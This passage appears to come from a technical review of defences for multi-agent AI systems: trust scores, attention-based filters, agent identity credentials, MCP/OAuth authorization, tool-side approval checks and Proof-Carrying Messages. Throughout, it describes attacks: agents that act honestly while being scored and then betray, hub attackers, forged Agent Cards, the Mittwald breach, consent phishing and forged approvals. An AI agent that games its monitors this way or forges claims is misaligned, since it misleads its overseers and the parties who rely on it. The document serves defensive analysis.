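Li and colleagues present DynaTrust as a defence against agents that build up trust before they attack, but the agents in the test had little time to build any. The test mixed in attack triggers at random, one for every five ordinary tasks. In a longer example of 100 turns, the hostile agent's score dropped after an attack at turn 7, but the system isolated it only at turn 69, after repeated attacks. This doesn't match the paper's claim that a single confident malicious act can make trust collapse. The jury could still block individual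 instructions in the meantime, but the attacks were fairly easy to judge because they drew on AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful requests. A plausible lie, such as a false report of forty sacks, would be much harder for a jury to detect.

### Trust from ten warm-up questions

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker that behaves well only while its behaviour is being scored. Six agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, and one always argued for a wrong answer. An attack counted as successful if an honest agent that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one.

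In the simplest defence, the agents first answer ten warm-up questions, and the system's owner squares each agent's accuracy to get its trust weight. An agent that answers 80% correctly gets a weight of 0.64, and one that answers 50% correctly gets 0.25. The weights then stay fixed. The other agents see the sender's weight next to each message, with instructions to follow the most trusted speakers.

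| Model | No trust weights | Warm-up weights, attacker wrong from the start | Warm-up weights, attacker honest during warm-up | Warm-up and random checks, attacker honest during warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

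The weights worked well against an attacker that gave wrong answers from the start, but they were worse than no defence against one that answered the warm-up questions correctly. With GPT-OSS 120B, the attack's success rate rose from 9% to 95%, because the system was now directing honest agents to follow the attacker. The attacker knew which questions were the warm-up, which Abedini and colleagues call a worst case. But an attacker planning a betrayal would also know that its earliest interactions will be watched most closely.

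The last column adds checks on a random 20% of later questions. With these checks, trust that keeps updating resisted the attacker for Ministral and Qwen, but with the other three models the attack still succeeded more often than with no trust weights. Abedini and colleagues nevertheless conclude that this kind of trust resists the attacker in general.

The paper's update rule may explain why, since it smooths the effect of each check so that one mistake doesn't ruin an honest agent's reputation. If the smoothing starts from zero, an attacker with a perfect warm-up still has a weight of 0.78 after two failed checks and 0.61 after three. It therefore outranks an honest agent that began at 0.64 until the third failure, which comes after about fifteen questions if one in five is checked. Checking more often or reacting more sharply would shorten this period. The bakeries could do the same by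 counting the sacks on random days without telling the mill which days.

Trust weights also limit an agent's influence only if the other agents hear from someone else. In the mathematical model that Abedini and colleagues fit to these discussions, an attacker at the hub, through which all messages pass, has the same influence whatever weight the others give it, because it is their only source. Without trust weights, hub attackers succeeded 65% of the time on average, compared with 33% when all agents could talk to each other. Reputation scores are therefore a poor defence against a hostile orchestrator.

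### Scoring messages by a model's attention

DynaTrust and the warm-up weights judge an agent by verdicts on its past behaviour. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, instead start from each message. Their method uses attention, the numbers inside a language model that determine how much each piece of text influences what the model produces next. A separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each message, and simple classifiers use its attention pattern to estimate whether the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. If any estimate is too high, the system blocks the message. The four attacks they test against include Agent-in-the-Middle, which three of them designed.

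The filter caught between 77% and 90% of malicious messages, depending on the task, the attack and how the agents were connected. It also kept a record for each agent and removed any agent that had more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 queries. This rule eventually removed every malicious agent and no honest ones.

He et al. did not test an agent that behaves well at first, but they argue that such an agent's record would expose it once it changed. This is plausible for an agent that turns hostile and stays hostile, and the short window has an advantage over a lifetime count because good conduct from months ago can't dilute recent offences. However, the agent would be removed only after at least 17 flagged queries, and one that cheated in every tenth message would never come near 80%.

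The method is also weakest at spotting false statements. On its own test data, the classifier for factual accuracy wrongly flagged 33% of messages that contained no factual error, so He and colleagues added a second model with web search to check doubtful claims. Neither the classifier nor the second model would help the bakeries catch a fluent, relevant and clear report that a mill had sent forty sacks when it had sent thirty.

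### What distrust costs honest agents

| Method | Tested on agents that behave well at first? | Measured cost to honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| DynaTrust | Yes, but with only about five honest tasks per attack | 2.2% of harmless tasks flagged |
| Warm-up weights | Yes, with ten honest answers | None reported |
| Attention-based scores | No | 6.7–9.6% of messages flagged in main tests |

The attention-based filter also raised the agents' error rate by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points when no attack was under way, although the paper's text reports a performance loss of under 2%.

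Abedini and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded but not how much influence honest agents lost. Some loss is certain, because ten questions are a small sample. An honest agent that is right 80% of the time has about a one in eight chance of getting six or fewer of the ten right, which would fix its weight at 0.36 or lower for the rest of the run instead of the 0.64 that matches its accuracy.

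New agents are the hardest to treat fairly. DynaTrust starts every agent at full trust, which is reasonable inside one company's system, where a disconnected agent can't sign up again. In an open market, the same rule would let a mill that lost its reputation return under a new name with a perfect score. Starting newcomers near zero removes the benefit of changing names, but then honest new mills also have to work their way up from a low score. A marketplace can safely give newcomers high trust only if new identities are hard to get.

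## Proposals for authenticating agents

New identities are hard to get when someone has to vouch for each one. Several standards bodies and companies have proposed credentials that tie an agent to a key, an operator or the person it works for. The proposals can stop different attacks because they tie agents to different things.

### Signatures, tokens and delegated access

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The mill keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Its software computes a signature from a message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the result. If someone then changes forty sacks to fifty, the check fails. A valid signature proves that a holder of the private key signed exactly this text, but not that the holder is the mill, so the bakeries also need a reliable way to learn which public key belongs to the mill. They might rely on a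 certificate, a document signed by an organisation they already trust, which states that a key belongs to a name.

An access token is a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of permission. A session token keeps someone logged in so they don't have to keep entering a password. Most tokens work for anyone who has them, including a thief. Engineers can tie a token to a private key so that a thief needs both, but many services still use tokens without this protection.

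Delegated access lets a program use an account without knowing the account's password. With OAuth, the usual standard for this, the program sends the user to a login page run by the service or its identity provider. The page shows what the program wants to do, and if the user agrees, an authorization server issues a token limited to those permissions.

### One payment, two agents and a bank

Suppose the bakeries' manager asks the purchasing agent to pay the mill's latest invoice, for £900. The purchasing agent gives the job to the company's payment agent, which calls the bank's payment service. A carefully built system might make these checks:

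| Step | Check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager logs in | Password and second factor | Someone with the manager's login details is present | Whether that person is the manager |
| The manager lets the purchasing agent arrange payments of up to £1,000 until Friday | Approval on a consent page, recorded in a token | Someone using the manager's account agreed to these limits | Whether they had this invoice in mind |
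| The purchasing agent contacts the payment agent | Each program's certificate | Both programs hold keys that the company issued | Whether hostile text has misled either one |
| The payment agent requests a token for the bank | The earlier token and the payment agent's certificate | The payment agent may act for the manager within the limits | Whether the purchasing agent passed on the right details |
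| The bank receives the payment request | The new token's signature, expiry date, intended recipient and limits | An issuer the bank recognises allowed a payment of this size | Whether the invoice is genuine |

If an attacker has put a new account number on the invoice, every check succeeds and the money goes to the attacker. The checks still make the theft harder, because a stranger can't call the bank directly and a successful fraud can't take more than £1,000 in one payment.

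### Signed Agent Cards

A signed Agent Card binds an agent's description to a key. The A2A specification makes signing optional and only recommends that clients verify a signature before trusting a card. A signature would expose the altered cards that Qiao and colleagues used in their flight-booking experiment, provided the client knew which key to expect. Otherwise, an impostor can sign a false card with its own key, and the signature will be valid. A card's signature can include a web address where the client can find the key, but this helps only if the client already has reason to trust the address.

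A signature on the card is also little evidence that the card is honest. The cryptocurrency service whose card Guirao Aguilera and colleagues judged malicious could have signed it, since the service presumably wrote the text. The signature does not cover later messages either, so it would not have prevented session smuggling.

A signed card would help the bakeries most after the first order. Their software could store the mill's key and stop if a later card came with a different one. An impostor would then have to steal the mill's key or persuade someone at the bakeries to accept a new key.

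### MCP authorization

MCP's authorization rules, which are based on OAuth, bind a client (the part of an application that connects to a server) to one server and a set of permissions. Authorization is optional in MCP, and servers on the user's computer normally get their credentials from local settings. A remote server that follows the rules must accept only tokens issued for it and must not forward a client's token to another service. Without these restrictions, a token issued for a weather service could be used to access a company's accounts.

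The November 2025 changes in Model Context Protocol (2025) include incremental consent. This lets a server request further permissions when a task needs them, so the user doesn't have to grant everything at the start.

The current revision went live on 28 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Most of it concerns how clients and servers communicate, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists several changes to authorization:

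- **Required: separate credentials for each authorization server.** A client must store its credentials under the name of the authorization server that issued them and must not use them with another. If the authorization server changes, the client must register again.
- **Partly required: checking who replied.** Authorization servers should include their name when they answer a client. If the name is there, the client must compare it with the one on record before it continues. Because servers may leave the name out, a client can't count on having anything to compare.
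- **Deprecated: automatic registration.** Clients could previously introduce themselves to an authorization server through a protocol called Dynamic Client Registration. The preferred method is now a Client ID Metadata Document, which a client's developer publishes at a web address that serves as the client's ID. This ties the client to a domain name, which is harder to imitate than a name typed into a form. The old method remains available for authorization servers that don't support the new one, and the project's policy guarantees at least twelve months before it removes a deprecated feature.

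The rule about separate credentials is the most relevant to relationship hijacking. If a familiar MCP server starts pointing to a different authorization server, the client can't reuse its existing credentials there. This protects against some takeovers, but not those in which the attacker keeps the same authorization server.

Official MCP software has not always enforced the protocol's security rules. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reported that a malicious server could redirect a client's OAuth exchange. The maintainers have fixed this. Cornelißen's *MCP-SDK* (2026) reviews five security notices that the project published a month later about its TypeScript software. One of the flaws made servers accept tokens issued for a different service, which breaks one of the specification's main security rules.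 Another could send one client's answers to a different client. Servers running the latest version can still have both flaws, because operators also have to change a setting to fix the first and their own code to fix the second.

### Workload identity

Workload identity binds a running program to its operator. Cloud engineers used it for ordinary software long before AI agents became common. In SPIFFE, an open standard, a supervising service checks where and how a program is running, then gives it a short-lived certificate. The payment agent could use this certificate to show that it is the program the bakeries deployed and not another program on the same network.

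Biometric Update describes a commercial version from Keyfactor, which issues each agent its own certificate. The company says this identity "cannot be forged or accidentally shared". That claim is too strong, because anyone who copies the private key can use the identity until the certificate expires or someone revokes it.

Checking these certificates at every call would prevent the unverified retries that Bappy and colleagues found in automated pipelines. But an agent keeps its certificate after it reads a hostile document or its owner turns dishonest. The certificate also doesn't identify the user. A purchasing agent shared by forty managers presents the same identity whichever manager it is working for.

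The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on carrying workload identities between systems. In March 2026, Kasselman and colleagues submitted a draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, that treats agents as workloads and combines their identities with OAuth instead of inventing a new protocol. One advantage of this approach is that companies already run most of the software it needs. The draft is not binding, and IETF drafts expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them.

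### Delegation credentials

Delegation credentials bind an agent to a person and a limited task. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, January 2025) proposes three linked tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third, a delegation token, shows that the user has authorized the agent to act within certain limits and for a certain time. The bank could verify all three and record both the manager and the payment agent.

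South and colleagues also suggest that people could describe an agent's limits in ordinary language, and software would turn the description into fixed permissions for them to review. This is easier than filling in a technical form, but the review matters because a mistake in the translation could grant the agent too much access.

Many companies let an agent use a person's own login, so other systems can't tell the agent from the person. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, an October 2025 paper from the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, argues that agents should instead identify themselves as acting on a user's behalf. It finds that existing standards work fairly well for simple agents inside one company, but less well when agents from different companies pass tasks to each other or when agents work for long periods without the user.

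The IETF's token exchange standard, RFC 8693, has provided part of what is needed since 2020. An agent can use it to swap one token for another with a different recipient, as the payment agent does before it calls the bank. The new token can list every party that has handled the request. However, the standard requires a service to base its decision only on the user and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as background information. The bank would therefore consider the manager and the payment agent but not the purchasing agent, even though the purchasing agent read the invoice.

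Under a draft that Senarath and Dissanayaka submitted to the IETF in 2025, the user would approve a particular agent by name, and the token would include that name. This would help when one application runs many agents, because approving one would not automatically approve the others.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper in February 2026 on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. The paper proposes a project to demonstrate how existing standards could apply to agents and asks companies for comments, but it sets no requirements.

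| Proposal | What it binds | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Signed Agent Card | A description to a key | In A2A 1.0.0, optional |
| MCP authorization | A client to a server and a set of permissions | Optional as a whole, with mandatory rules for those who use it |
| Workload identity | A running program to its operator | In use for ordinary software; neither A2A nor MCP requires it |
| Token exchange | A user and a current actor to a recipient | Published standard, optional |
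| Agent-specific delegation credentials | An agent to a person and a limited task | Research proposals and drafts |

The proposals complement each other, and the payment example uses three of them. But a developer can comply fully with both A2A and MCP without using any of the proposals.

### The Mittwald breach

Mittwald, a German company that hosts websites for web agencies, ran an MCP server that let customers connect AI assistants to its control panel, mStudio. In autumn 2026, an attacker used a flaw in that server to get into 56 customer projects. The company's managing director, Robert Meyer, published a timeline on 7 November. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) summarises it in English.

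The attacker first tested the flaw on 21 October, then spent several days behaving much like an ordinary customer. On 27 October, the attacker registered a new account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. Mittwald noticed the break-in eight days later, on 4 November, and switched off the MCP server.

The attacker took session tokens rather than passwords. Each token gave its holder the customer's own rights in mStudio, including access to every project the customer could reach. A second login factor gave no protection because the customer had already passed that check when the service issued the token. Mittwald has since revoked all the tokens and says it has found no sign that customer data was published.

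This was a clear case of a compromised counterpart. Customers had connected their assistants to the right server, run by the right company, and the attacker did not need to mislead any of the assistants. A signed description or a server certificate would have been valid throughout.

Narrower permissions would have helped more. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, advises customers of similar services to check whether they can restrict a token to certain projects or to read-only access. Such restrictions would have limited what a stolen token could access, although an agency that wanted its assistant to manage every client's website would still have needed a broad token. Delegation credentials could have separated the assistant's rights from the customer's. Mittwald advises customers to look for remote-login users they did not create, and delegation credentials could have withheld the right to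 create them, which an assistant that updates web pages doesn't need.

Tying each token to a private key might also have helped, but the MCP server had to act on the customers' behalf, so it would probably have needed the keys too. Whether the attacker could have used the keys depends on what the flaw was. According to *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026), it is unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in the open-source MCP software. Mittwald had promised a detailed account for the following week but had not published it by 13 November, when Cornelißen wrote.

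The July revision of MCP had removed sessions from the protocol three months earlier, but that made no difference here because those sessions tracked a connection between a client and a server, while the stolen tokens belonged to mStudio's login system.

Meyer believes the attacker used AI, because only seconds passed between some steps that would have taken a person much longer. An ordinary script would also be that fast, and Mittwald gave no other evidence. On the night before 12 November, attackers used a flaw in the company's website for another attack. Mittwald found no access to its internal systems that time, but it kept the MCP server offline.

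### BluePhishing

The Mittwald attacker stole access that customers had given to a genuine service. In BluePhishing, the victim approves the attacker's agent on a genuine Microsoft page.

Microsoft Entra Agent ID gives AI agents identities in a company's cloud directory. Compass Security (2026) explains that the service extends the system Microsoft already used for ordinary applications. Companies create agents from a template called a blueprint, which can come from another organisation.

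The security company Proofpoint published the research as *BluePhishing* in November 2026. Antipov's *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами* (2026) is the fullest news account. The attacker prepares a blueprint and sends someone at the target company a link to Microsoft's real consent screen. An administrator can approve access for the whole organisation, while an ordinary employee can share only their own. After approval, the attacker can create up to 250 agent identities in the company's directory without stealing a password. In Proofpoint's experiment, such an agent could read information about the company's users and groups.

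As of mid-November, BluePhishing was a demonstration by researchers, although Fadilpašić's (2026) headline, *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents*, attributes it to criminals. Antipov reports that Proofpoint had tested it only in an experiment and that there was no evidence of real attacks. eSecurity Planet's *BluePhishing* (2026) also describes a demonstration by researchers.

However, criminals do use the method it builds on. IC3 (2026), the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime, warns that attackers have used "OAuth consent phishing" against prominent people, their relatives and their acquaintances since late 2025. The attackers pose as officials or journalists, for example, and get the target to approve a malicious application. They could also ask targets to approve an agent blueprint, so real attacks of this kind would not be surprising.

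Stronger authentication of the agents would not have stopped the attack in the experiment, because Microsoft's system created their identities, which were as genuine as those of any other agent in the directory. The weak point was the approval, where the person had to judge an unfamiliar blueprint from a page that looked trustworthy because it was a real Microsoft page.

Antipov writes that the system automatically gives an approved blueprint the right to create agents, and that administrators cannot withdraw this right separately. In Proofpoint's tests, some permissions that new agents inherited from the blueprint did not appear in the administration tools. Proofpoint recommends restricting who can approve outside blueprints and watching the logs for new agents. Microsoft planned to let ordinary users create blueprints by default from November 2026. Proofpoint had told Microsoft about the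 technique before publishing it.

### The case for giving every agent an identity

A more ambitious proposal would give every agent a verifiable identity that can be traced to a responsible person or company. The case for this is strongest where agents deal with strangers. Convincing impersonation used to take a lot of human effort, so criminals mostly saved it for valuable targets. Agents can now send every bakery in the country a plausible message in the style of the mill that supplies it. Examining the style more closely won't help the bakeries detect the fraud, but requiring a key that the impostor doesn't have would.

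Identity would also make cheating riskier, because a mill couldn't escape its reputation by changing its name. The bakeries would know whom to sue, and other customers could learn of the fraud. If an intruder took over an honest mill's agent, the mill could revoke that agent's credentials while keeping its own name and history.

Credentials are less useful when only some agents have them. As long as many honest agents lack them, the bakeries can't treat a missing credential as a warning without losing good suppliers. This is the best argument for making identity universal instead of leaving it to each developer.

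Universal identity might also have protected Ash, whose software could have demanded a credential that only Chris had.

### Stolen credentials and real names

An identity system makes credentials more valuable to thieves, because other parties check the holder of a credential less carefully. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used an AI agent framework to search GitHub for secrets that developers had left in public code. The attackers' agents used these secrets to log in as legitimate applications and act inside the companies that used those applications. Unlike BluePhishing, this happened in real attacks. Short-lived credentials and keys in protected hardware reduce the risk, but a system that accepts a stolen credential will record the thief's actions under the victim's name.

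The developer of the false Postmark connector reportedly used a real name, so a real name doesn't guarantee good intentions. Traceability deters people who have something to lose and whom a court can reach, but it is less effective against someone in a country that won't cooperate or a company set up to last only six months.

### Privacy and central control

If an agent uses the same identifier with every service, those services could combine their records to track its user. For example, they could link a medical appointment, a loan comparison and a birthday present order to the same person. One remedy is to give each service a different identifier, which OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth, already allows. The clinic and the lender then can't match their records by identifier alone.

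But reputation depends on making that connection. If a dishonest buyer's agent shows each mill a different identifier, the second mill can't learn from the first mill's experience. An issuer could reveal the link between identifiers only in a dispute, which would protect privacy from the mills but not from the issuer.

The issuer could also refuse credentials to a small developer or cut off an agent that a government dislikes, and its mistakes would affect everyone who relied on it. For example, Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) points out that in Microsoft's system, anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can access every agent identity made from it, whichever company's directory that identity is in. Several independent issuers would limit any one issuer's power, but the bakeries would then have to decide which to trust.

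Limiting the requirement to high-stakes dealings would avoid much of the conflict. A mill has good reason to ask who is behind an order for a year's supply of flour, but an agent that is only checking today's price could remain anonymous.

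## Checking authority at the tool instead of trusting the sender

An agent with a verified identity can still ask for a payment that nobody approved. The payment tool can guard against this by checking every request for approval, whoever sends it. Action-authorization separation has a similar aim but leaves the decision to the agent's model, which can be persuaded, unlike ordinary software that compares signatures.

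### A $100 reimbursement

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a $100 expense claim. The company's records show that the claim has no approval, but the agent that handles reimbursements can't see those records. Another agent sends the reimbursement agent a message containing a signed approval. Whether the claim is paid depends on three trust boundaries: communication, authorization and execution.

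Communication covers who may deliver messages to whom. An agent may be allowed to pass on an approval for a payment without being allowed to approve the payment itself. Authorization covers whose signatures are enough to approve the payment. Execution covers which agents may ask the payment tool to pay, and whether the tool checks the approval first.

Before it pays, the tool checks that the signatures are genuine and recent, that they refer to this payment and this version of the claim, and that enough different approvers have signed. Two signatures from one approver count as one. The tool can't look up the company's records, so it can't tell whether what the approvers signed is true.

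### How many approvers an attacker needs

The authority cut is the smallest number of approvers an attacker must compromise to produce a valid approval of a false claim. An approval rule amounts to a list of groups, any one of which may approve the payment. The cut, written κ, is the size of the smallest group Q on that list:

κ = min |Q|

If one manager can approve alone, κ is 1. Under a two-of-three rule, the groups that can approve are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}, so κ is 2. Because κ is the size of the smallest group that can approve, a company that normally requires two signatures but lets its finance director approve alone in an emergency has a κ of 1.

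The formula assumes that each approver controls a separate key. If two approvers keep their keys on the same laptop, an attacker who compromises that laptop gets both. The formula also assumes that honest approvers never sign a false claim without grounds, which is harder to guarantee. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

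Suppose payment approvers were equally careless and made their mistakes independently. A single approver would let a false request through 86% of the time, and two required approvers would let it through 75% of the time. Under a two-of-three rule, with all three seeing the request, it would pass 95% of the time, because any two careless approvers would be enough. A two-of-three rule therefore protects better than a single approver against stolen keys, but can do worse when approvers are inattentive. Finance staff probably read more carefully than testers with nothing at stake. Anthropic was also arguing for its own automated check, which caught 89% of the same commands.

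Approvers also have to approve the same thing. In an example from *Provable Compliance* (2026), a bank payment file needs two approvers, and the system doesn't permit payment until both approvals contain the same hash of the file. Otherwise, someone could change an account number between the two approvals.

Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that an approval adds real protection only if a compromised agent can't produce it and it states exactly what is being approved. They audited ten systems for running agents and found that none produces an approval record an outsider could verify. Good records don't prevent inattentive approvals, and flooding a simulated human approver with requests still succeeded 45–60% of the time in their tests. Confirming on a second device was not measurably better than a trusted confirmation on the same computer.

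### What models requested and what the tool did

Zhu and colleagues ran simulated tasks of this kind with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick, but several experiments have valid results for only one or two of the models.

The test of the tool's check ran 240 trials on each of the four models. In every trial, the claim was false and the proof of approval was invalid. Nemotron sent the tool a request to act in 52.1% of trials, Llama in 54.2%, GPT-5.4 in 0.8% and Claude in none. The tool carried out none of these requests because it is designed to reject every invalid proof, so the result would be the same for any model, provided the agent has no other way to pay. The request rates are more informative because they show that, without the check, Nemotron and Llama would have acted in more than half of the trials.

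After each of the 257 rejections, the software showed the model the true state of the records, and the model chose a safe next step, such as asking for confirmation. An agent can therefore recover from a refusal, although recovery was easy here because the model had just seen the correct information.

Authenticated delegation, in which a message proves both who sent it and that the sender has delegated authority, made models more willing to act on true and false claims alike. They acted on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often than when the claims were unsigned, and the increase for true claims was similar. The models saw the same text whether a claim was true or false, so they could not tell which it was. In practice, an honest approver's signature is some evidence that a claim is true, so some extra trust would be reasonable. These results come from 24 tasks and two models,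 Claude and Nemotron.

That experiment changed identity and authority together. A second study, with 60 tasks and three models, tested identity cues that gave no authority to act. The table shows how often each model chose to act on a false claim.

| Model | Unsigned claim | Wording that asserts authority | Verified identity | Outdated or out-of-scope identity | Irrelevant metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
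| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.3% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 46.7% | 95.0% |

Identity cues had no consistent effect. A verified identity made no difference to Claude or Llama and stopped Nemotron from acting at all, even on true claims. Irrelevant metadata also changed Nemotron's behaviour a great deal, so it may have been reacting to the format of the message. Claude acted on no false claims, but it didn't act on any true ones either. In a separate experiment with a two-of-three rule, it acted on only 0.8% of true claims.

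In another test, the attacker controlled some of the approvers. No false claim got through while the number of compromised approvers was below the authority cut. Once it reached the cut, every false claim got through, because the signatures were valid and the tool could not check the facts. These results come only from Llama, because Claude and Nemotron failed a preliminary check that partly screened out cautious behaviour. Llama made no requests below the cut, but this is weak evidence that it is cautious in general, since its request rate in the invalid-proof trials was 54.2%.

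The route a message took mattered little if its final text stayed the same. None of 27 comparisons between routes, across four models, met the study's threshold of a clear 10-point difference. When the agents along the way could rewrite the message, outcomes varied much more between routes. Under one approval rule, GPT-5.4 completed actions on false claims 33 points less often on one route than on another, while Llama completed them 7 points more often.

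### Evidence from someone other than the sender

A payment tool can check who approved a payment, but agents also report what they have done, and other agents act on those reports. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an agent that asks another to refund $120 on an order. The first agent reports that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 and that the refund software passed its tests. A signed Agent Card or message would show who is making these claims but not whether they are true, because an agent can also sign false claims.

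Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM) is a protocol that attaches records to the claims in an agent's messages. Someone other than the agent makes these records. A separate service, the attesting signer, holds all the keys, so the agent has none. The signer also keeps a log of the agent's tool calls that the agent can't write to. Important calls go through an executor, a program that runs the tool in the agent's place and reports the result directly to the signer. To send a message, the agent writes the text and chooses the supporting records, and the signer signs the whole package in that agent's name without judging whether the claims are true.

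The log is a Merkle tree. Software hashes each record, then combines the hashes in pairs until one value is left, which the signer signs. To prove that a record is in the log, the sender supplies only the hashes needed to recompute that value. A log of n records requires about log₂ n hashes, which is ten for 1,000 records and twenty for a million. If anyone alters the record, the recomputed value won't match the signed one.

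The receiver first checks the signature against a key it already trusts, and confirms that the message is meant for it and isn't a replay. It then checks that the records are in the log and come from the sender's own session. Each claim gets one of three results:

- **Proven:** a record made by someone other than the agent shows what the claim states.
- **Unproven:** there is no evidence, the evidence is only the agent's own report, or the receiver can't tell whether it matches.
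- **Failed:** the claim is malformed, or its evidence is invalid or doesn't support it.

A failed claim leads the receiver to reject the whole message. It should treat an unproven claim as no more than the sender's word.

Agents choose the names of their own calls, so a person might approve a harmless call with a misleading name. The receiver therefore also checks the record of what the call was. A named person first approves the exact terms of any standing permission, which lasts at most 24 hours. An agent can pass on a narrower permission but never a wider one. If Alice allowed refunds of up to $200, a request for $500 fails regardless of the explanation.

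### How well Proof-Carrying Messages worked

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages from real runs of the software, 712 of them false. The false messages included invented events, altered records, replays and expired permissions. PCM rejected 626 of them, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10 (1.4%). All ten relied on outdated evidence. Five cited a test that had passed earlier but failed after someone changed the code. The other five cited a file that a later write had replaced.

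PCM missed two of the four targets set in advance. The first was to accept no false messages. The second was to prove at least 99% of well-supported honest claims, and it proved 76 of 78 (97.4%). The other two claims concerned websites that the agent had reached but that answered "not found". The log recorded those answers as failures, so the receiver rejected two honest messages. Another 12 of the 83 honest messages were left unproven because the sender had not asked the receiver to check that the approval covered the particular request. PCM met the other two targets, since it never proved a claim that rested only on the agent's own report, and two separately written checking programs agreed on all 926 messages.

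The same false messages went to models of existing protocols:

| What the receiver checks | False messages accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 |
| A2A with signed Agent Cards | 712 |
| A signature on each message, with replay checks | 682 |
| Receipts showing that records are in a trusted log (SCITT) | 550 |
| Signed records of what a person authorised (AP2, a payments protocol) | 504 |
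| The last three together | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

This comparison favours PCM. Ghosh chose the types of false message and modelled the protocols from their specifications instead of running their software. Most of these protocols were never meant to show whether a test had passed. PCM's own figure of 1.4% is also somewhat flattering, because it partly reflects cases Ghosh had already used to improve the protocol. In the first run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 false messages, including one that used approval of a $5 refund to support a $50 request. Ghosh then fixed several faults and ran an expanded version of the same benchmark.

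Checking a message takes about a millisecond. A message with one claim is typically 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, roughly 7 to 13 times the size of the same request without proof, and the sender waits about a second for the log to catch up. Running the signer and executor where the agent can't interfere with them probably adds more overhead, but the paper gives no figure for it.

### Claims that records cannot prove

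A record shows that an event happened, but not that its result still holds. Receivers can refuse old evidence, and they can compare a file's current contents with the recorded hash. Ghosh proposes that a later version include every record since the event, at roughly one kilobyte each. In the current version, the sender chooses which records to disclose, so the disclosed records can't prove that something did not happen. A record that a test passed also doesn't show that the test checked anything useful.

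For the bakeries, the log's main limit is that it records only what software did. It could show that the mill's stock system has an entry for forty sacks, but not that forty sacks are on the lorry.

The protection also depends on who runs the signer. If hostile text misleads the mill's agent into reporting a delivery that the mill's systems never recorded, a signer beyond the agent's control would leave that claim unproven. But if the mill's owner is cheating and runs the signer, the owner can put false records in the log. PCM would then do little to protect the bakeries from betrayal unless they insisted on a signer run by someone else. Anyone who steals the signer's key can forge messages, permissions and log entries.

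### Do fixed checks get in the way?

The main objection to fixed checks is that they slow work down and can't allow for every legitimate action. The best evidence for this comes from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 60 tasks in which agents discover necessary steps as they go. For example, a shopping site may ask for a code it has just sent by email. Without attacks or defences, GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks. With a filter that chose the permitted tools at the start, it completed 8.3%, and with CaMeL, which fixes the plan in advance, it completed none. With two defences that adjust their rules along the way, it completed 6.7% and 30.0%.

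These are older models, and every task in AgentDyn requires a change of plan, compared with only 6 of the 97 in AgentDojo. CaMeL's score of zero therefore comes from the kind of work it suits worst. But many real jobs also require unexpected changes of plan, and people will soon turn off a defence that blocks all of those jobs.

One approach is to check only the agent's final action and let it choose the steps that lead there. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added four fixed checks to an airline booking system, such as whether a reservation qualifies for cancellation. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% because the checks blocked forbidden changes that would have made the task fail. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers did not repeat that test.

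The cancellation check was right all 161 times it blocked something, but the baggage check was right only 2 times out of 42. A fixed rule makes the same mistake every time, so a company needs to test each rule before relying on it. This approach also works only for rules that software can apply using current records, such as a payment limit. It can't check whether a supplier's excuse is reasonable.

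Another reply is to let the rules expand under supervision. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) turns the user's request into narrow permissions, which ordinary software enforces. If the agent needs a step that the permissions don't cover, a separate model reviews it and can add a limited permission. In one test under attack, Llama 3.3 70B completed 44.3% of tasks with these additions, 35.8% without them, and 40.1% with no defence. The additions barely affected security, as attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time with them and 4.8% without. The evaluation did not include AgentDyn's tasks, so it doesn't show how ToolFence would handle the hardest cases the objection raises.

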